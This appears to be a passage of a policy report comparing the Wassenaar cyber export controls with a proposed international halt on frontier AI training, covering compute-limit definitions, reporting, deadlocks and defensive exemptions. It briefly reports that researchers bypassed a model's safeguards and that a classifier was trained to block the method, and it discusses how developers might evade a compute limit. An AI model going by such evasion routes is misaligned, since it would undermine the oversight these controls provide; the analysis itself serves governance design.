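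The United States adopted the amended entries in October 2021 and added a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send the listed tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The American company could now send its testing software to the bank in Frankfurt, but it would still need a licence to send it to a Chinese government agency.

The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without permission from the system's owner or operator. On a literal reading, a company could not use the exception to supply a police force, even in a friendly country, that planned to plant spyware on suspects' phones.

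The bureau used 2020 exports under the existing entries that the rule changed to estimate the rule's burden. About one in eight shipments (120 of 980) had gone to countries where exports would now need a licence. The 2015 draft would have required a licence to export the tools to almost any country. The comparison is rough, because those entries also cover other goods, but it shows how much an exception can narrow a rule without removing anything from the list.

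### Consulting before the text is fixed

Forty-one governments agreed on the definition before most security researchers could comment on the American version. Correcting a few phrases then took an international negotiation, and in the meantime the United States, which had most of the world's cybersecurity companies, did not apply the controls. Pritzker promised that public comment periods would become standard. Maurer recommended that officials also hold consultations at security research conferences, because the Commerce Department's advisory committees did not reach that community.

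Designers of a halt should apply this lesson in full. The drafters of a compute limit would have to decide which operations to count, even though a number looks easier to define than intrusion software. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations per training run, and a company uses 6 × 10²³ to pretrain a model and another 6 × 10²³ for reinforcement learning. The company is within the limit if these count as two runs, but 20 per cent over it if they count as one. The drafters would also have to decide whether to count the operations an older model uses to write training examples for a new one. Engineers who train models could tell them which of these choices developers would exploit.

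A ban on some AI research, like the one in the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence, would be harder to define and could repeat the mistakes of the intrusion software entry. A technique that makes a chatbot cheaper to run might also make a dangerous model cheaper to train. Researchers who study how models reach their answers could worry, as security researchers did in 2015, that officials would treat protective work as what the rule was meant to stop.

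Consultation carries a risk for a halt that it did not carry for the cyber controls. Developers would learn from a public comment period that a limit was coming and might start their largest training runs early, much as Chinese companies stockpiled chips before American export controls took effect. Governments could reduce this risk by freezing new runs above a provisional limit while they settled the details.

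Drafters would also have to distinguish advice about the definition from opposition to the rule, because many of the people who understand frontier training work for companies that would lose money in a halt. According to Korzak, concerns about cybersecurity muted the original human rights concerns for several years in the American debate over spyware. Drafters could therefore consult academics and former employees as well, and ask company engineers how to count operations without letting them decide whether there should be a limit.

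### Uneven national application

The Wassenaar members agreed on the wording of the controls but applied it differently. Hacking Team, a company in Milan, openly sold the kind of spyware that the 2013 entries were meant to control. Maurer quotes a Symantec executive's 2016 testimony that Italian officials had given Hacking Team a global licence, which let it export its products to many countries. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of the company's files, which showed that its clients included security agencies in more than 20 countries, among them Sudan.

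That same month, American companies were still commenting on a draft rule that would have made them apply for a licence to send testing software to a German bank. If the United States had adopted it, exporting a defensive tool could have been harder for an American company than exporting spyware was for Hacking Team.

Designers of a halt should expect governments to interpret its limits generously for their own companies, especially because much more would be at stake than with cyber tools. A halt could not leave each decision to national governments, as Wassenaar does, because one lenient government could defeat it even if all the others complied.

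An agreement would therefore need inspectors who did not work for the government they inspected and a common method of counting operations. Both would be easier to establish for a compute limit than for spyware licences, which leave more to national judgment. It would also be harder for an AI developer than for a spyware firm to move to a country with looser rules, because the developer would have to take thousands of chips with it or buy new ones while inspectors tracked the chips.

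### Common reporting

Wassenaar members tell each other when they refuse a licence to export dual-use goods to a non-member, but they do not have to publish anything. Bromley and Maletta found that very few states publish detailed figures on dual-use exports. Britain and Switzerland release enough detail to identify licences for surveillance tools, and only Switzerland also shows refusals. In several other countries, journalists have had to file freedom of information requests to get licensing data. Bromley and Maletta recommend that states agree on minimum standards for publishing it.

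Maurer suggested that governments could require companies to report exports for a few years before requiring licenses for them, and use the reports to design a narrower control. The Wassenaar members introduced licensing without first collecting such data, which is one reason nobody can tell how the controls affected the industry.

The reporting lesson applies fully to a halt, and governments could act on it before agreeing to stop anything. Developers could report the number of operations used in each large training run, including later stages such as reinforcement learning, along with the number and location of the chips. Drafters would then know how many runs a given limit would have stopped. Outsiders now have to estimate much of this information, and their estimates for Anthropic were typically too high. Waiting for a few years of reports would take too long, though, because better algorithms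 could make the first year's figures out of date.

Every member should have to report, even if it has no large training runs to declare. Gaps in the EU's figures on surveillance exports are hard to interpret because a missing report might mean that a country exported nothing or that its officials did not reply. For AI, inspectors could also check reports against chip registries and electricity use. If companies objected that detailed figures would reveal trade secrets, inspectors could keep them confidential and publish national totals.

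### Updating a limit when consensus fails

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it has used its veto to stop updates to the Wassenaar lists, according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Members still agreed some changes in 2024, though the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) attributes their small number to Russia's behaviour. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated the lists again in 2025.

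France, Germany, Italy and several other EU countries responded by adopting national lists for some emerging technologies. These lists differed in wording and coverage, so exporters could face different rules in neighbouring countries. To restore a common list, all EU member states told the Commission in May 2025 that they had accepted commitments to control additional items.

The Commission can add items to the EU list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in international groups or treaties. It judged that these included commitments they had made as Wassenaar members, even if Wassenaar had not yet listed the items. It added the items to the EU list in September 2025. ESU's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, then had two months to object. The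 new list took effect in November.

The EU added more items in the same way in 2026, though The Brussels Times names no hacking tools among them. The European Commission's power to amend the list this way ran for five years from September 2021, and its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) argues for extending it by another five.

A deadlock would damage a halt more than it damages Wassenaar. When Wassenaar members fail to agree, new technologies stay off the list, but the existing entries still cover the old ones. A compute limit, however, weakens every year that members fail to lower it, because training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, then after two years a training run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁵ at the start, which is more than OpenAI used for GPT-4. Even if a halt slowed the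 improvement to 1.9-fold a year, after a four-year deadlock developers could achieve within the limit what would have taken about 13 times as much compute at the start.

The EU's solution would not work well for a halt. A group of states can usefully add export controls on its own, but it would fall behind its rivals if it alone lowered its training limit.

Designers would therefore have to agree at the start on a way to change the limit without unanimity. The Montreal Protocol is one model. If its members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out of chemicals already covered, and the decision binds even the states that voted against it. The majority must include most developing and most developed members. The United States and China might refuse to accept such a rule for AI, or might withdraw if other countries outvoted them.

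The treaty could avoid this problem with a schedule that lowers the limit by a set factor each year unless members agree to change it. If members deadlocked, the reductions would continue. The schedule might be too strict if algorithms improved more slowly than expected, but each state would know what it was accepting when it signed.

### Exempting defensive work

The exemptions in the cyber controls work because officials can look at a particular transfer and do not have to decide whether the tool itself is defensive. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure covers a researcher who explains a flaw to the manufacturer so that it can be fixed, but not one who sells the same explanation to a spyware company. The American licence exception also depends on who receives a tool and what the exporter knows about its intended use.

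People often could not decide whether a cyber tool was for defense or attack. Bratus and colleagues describe automatic exploit generation, in which software searches for flaws and writes exploits for them. Defenders can use the results to choose which flaws to repair first, but the same program would help an attacker.

A training run has no recipient or completed transaction for an inspector to examine. A developer might sincerely want to train a model that repairs software, but the model would have to learn how code fails, which is also what an attacker needs to know. Anthropic's Fable 5 showed both abilities when Amazon's researchers bypassed its safeguards. If a halt exempted training for defensive purposes, any company could claim the exemption and then produce the kind of model a cyber trigger was meant to prevent.

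An exemption for defenders would therefore have to cover the use of existing models. Governments could let banks, hospitals and software companies use the strongest models to find flaws in their own systems, while restricting access for others. Anthropic's Project Glasswing already gives selected organisations this kind of access.

The terms could follow the American licence exception: users would need permission from the owner of the system they are testing, and a provider would have to cut off anyone it had reason to suspect of attacking other systems. A provider that keeps the model on its own servers can withdraw access more easily than an exporter can recover software it has already delivered, but nobody could withdraw access to a model that people had already downloaded.

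Some training could continue. A model that only distinguishes malware from harmless files might need far less compute than the limit, so it would not require an exemption. A halt that restricted post-training would need to let developers repair safeguards, as Anthropic did when it trained a new classifier to block Amazon's method. This allowance would resemble the exemption for incident response, and a developer could abuse it by improving a model's abilities while claiming to make it safer. But inspectors could test the model before and after the change, and reject the change if it made the model better at hacking.

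Limiting the exemption to access has a serious drawback. If a state outside the agreement trained a stronger model for attacking networks, defenders inside it could not train one to match. The cyber controls don't create this problem, because every country may develop defensive tools at home. Defenders could use the halt to repair as much software as possible with existing models, and they have the advantage of seeing their own source code. Still, however the exemption was worded, governments that expected an outsider to succeed would have a strong reason to resume training.

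Export controls exempt published information, so a researcher who publishes a technique frees everyone to share it. A halt that restricted research would have to reverse this exemption, because publishing a way to train models with much less compute would help every potential violator at once. Banning such publications would raise free speech objections that the cyber controls largely avoid.

### How far each lesson carries over

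| Lesson from the cyber controls | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consult practitioners before fixing a definition | Fully | A bad definition can cover harmless work or leave loopholes whichever act the rule restricts |
| Require reports in a common format | Fully | Governments need comparable figures to set a limit and check compliance, and can start collecting them before a halt |
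| Expect uneven national application | Partly | Governments would again favour their own companies, but a halt could not tolerate it and would need common inspectors |
| Provide a way to update the rule without consensus | Partly | A halt needs updates more urgently, but some states cannot safely lower the limit alone, as the EU can add export controls |
| Exempt work by its defensive purpose | Not at all for training above the limit | One run can produce both defensive and offensive abilities, so the exemption has to cover access to existing models |
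| Exempt published information | Not at all for restricted research | Publishing a more efficient training method would make the halt easier to break everywhere |
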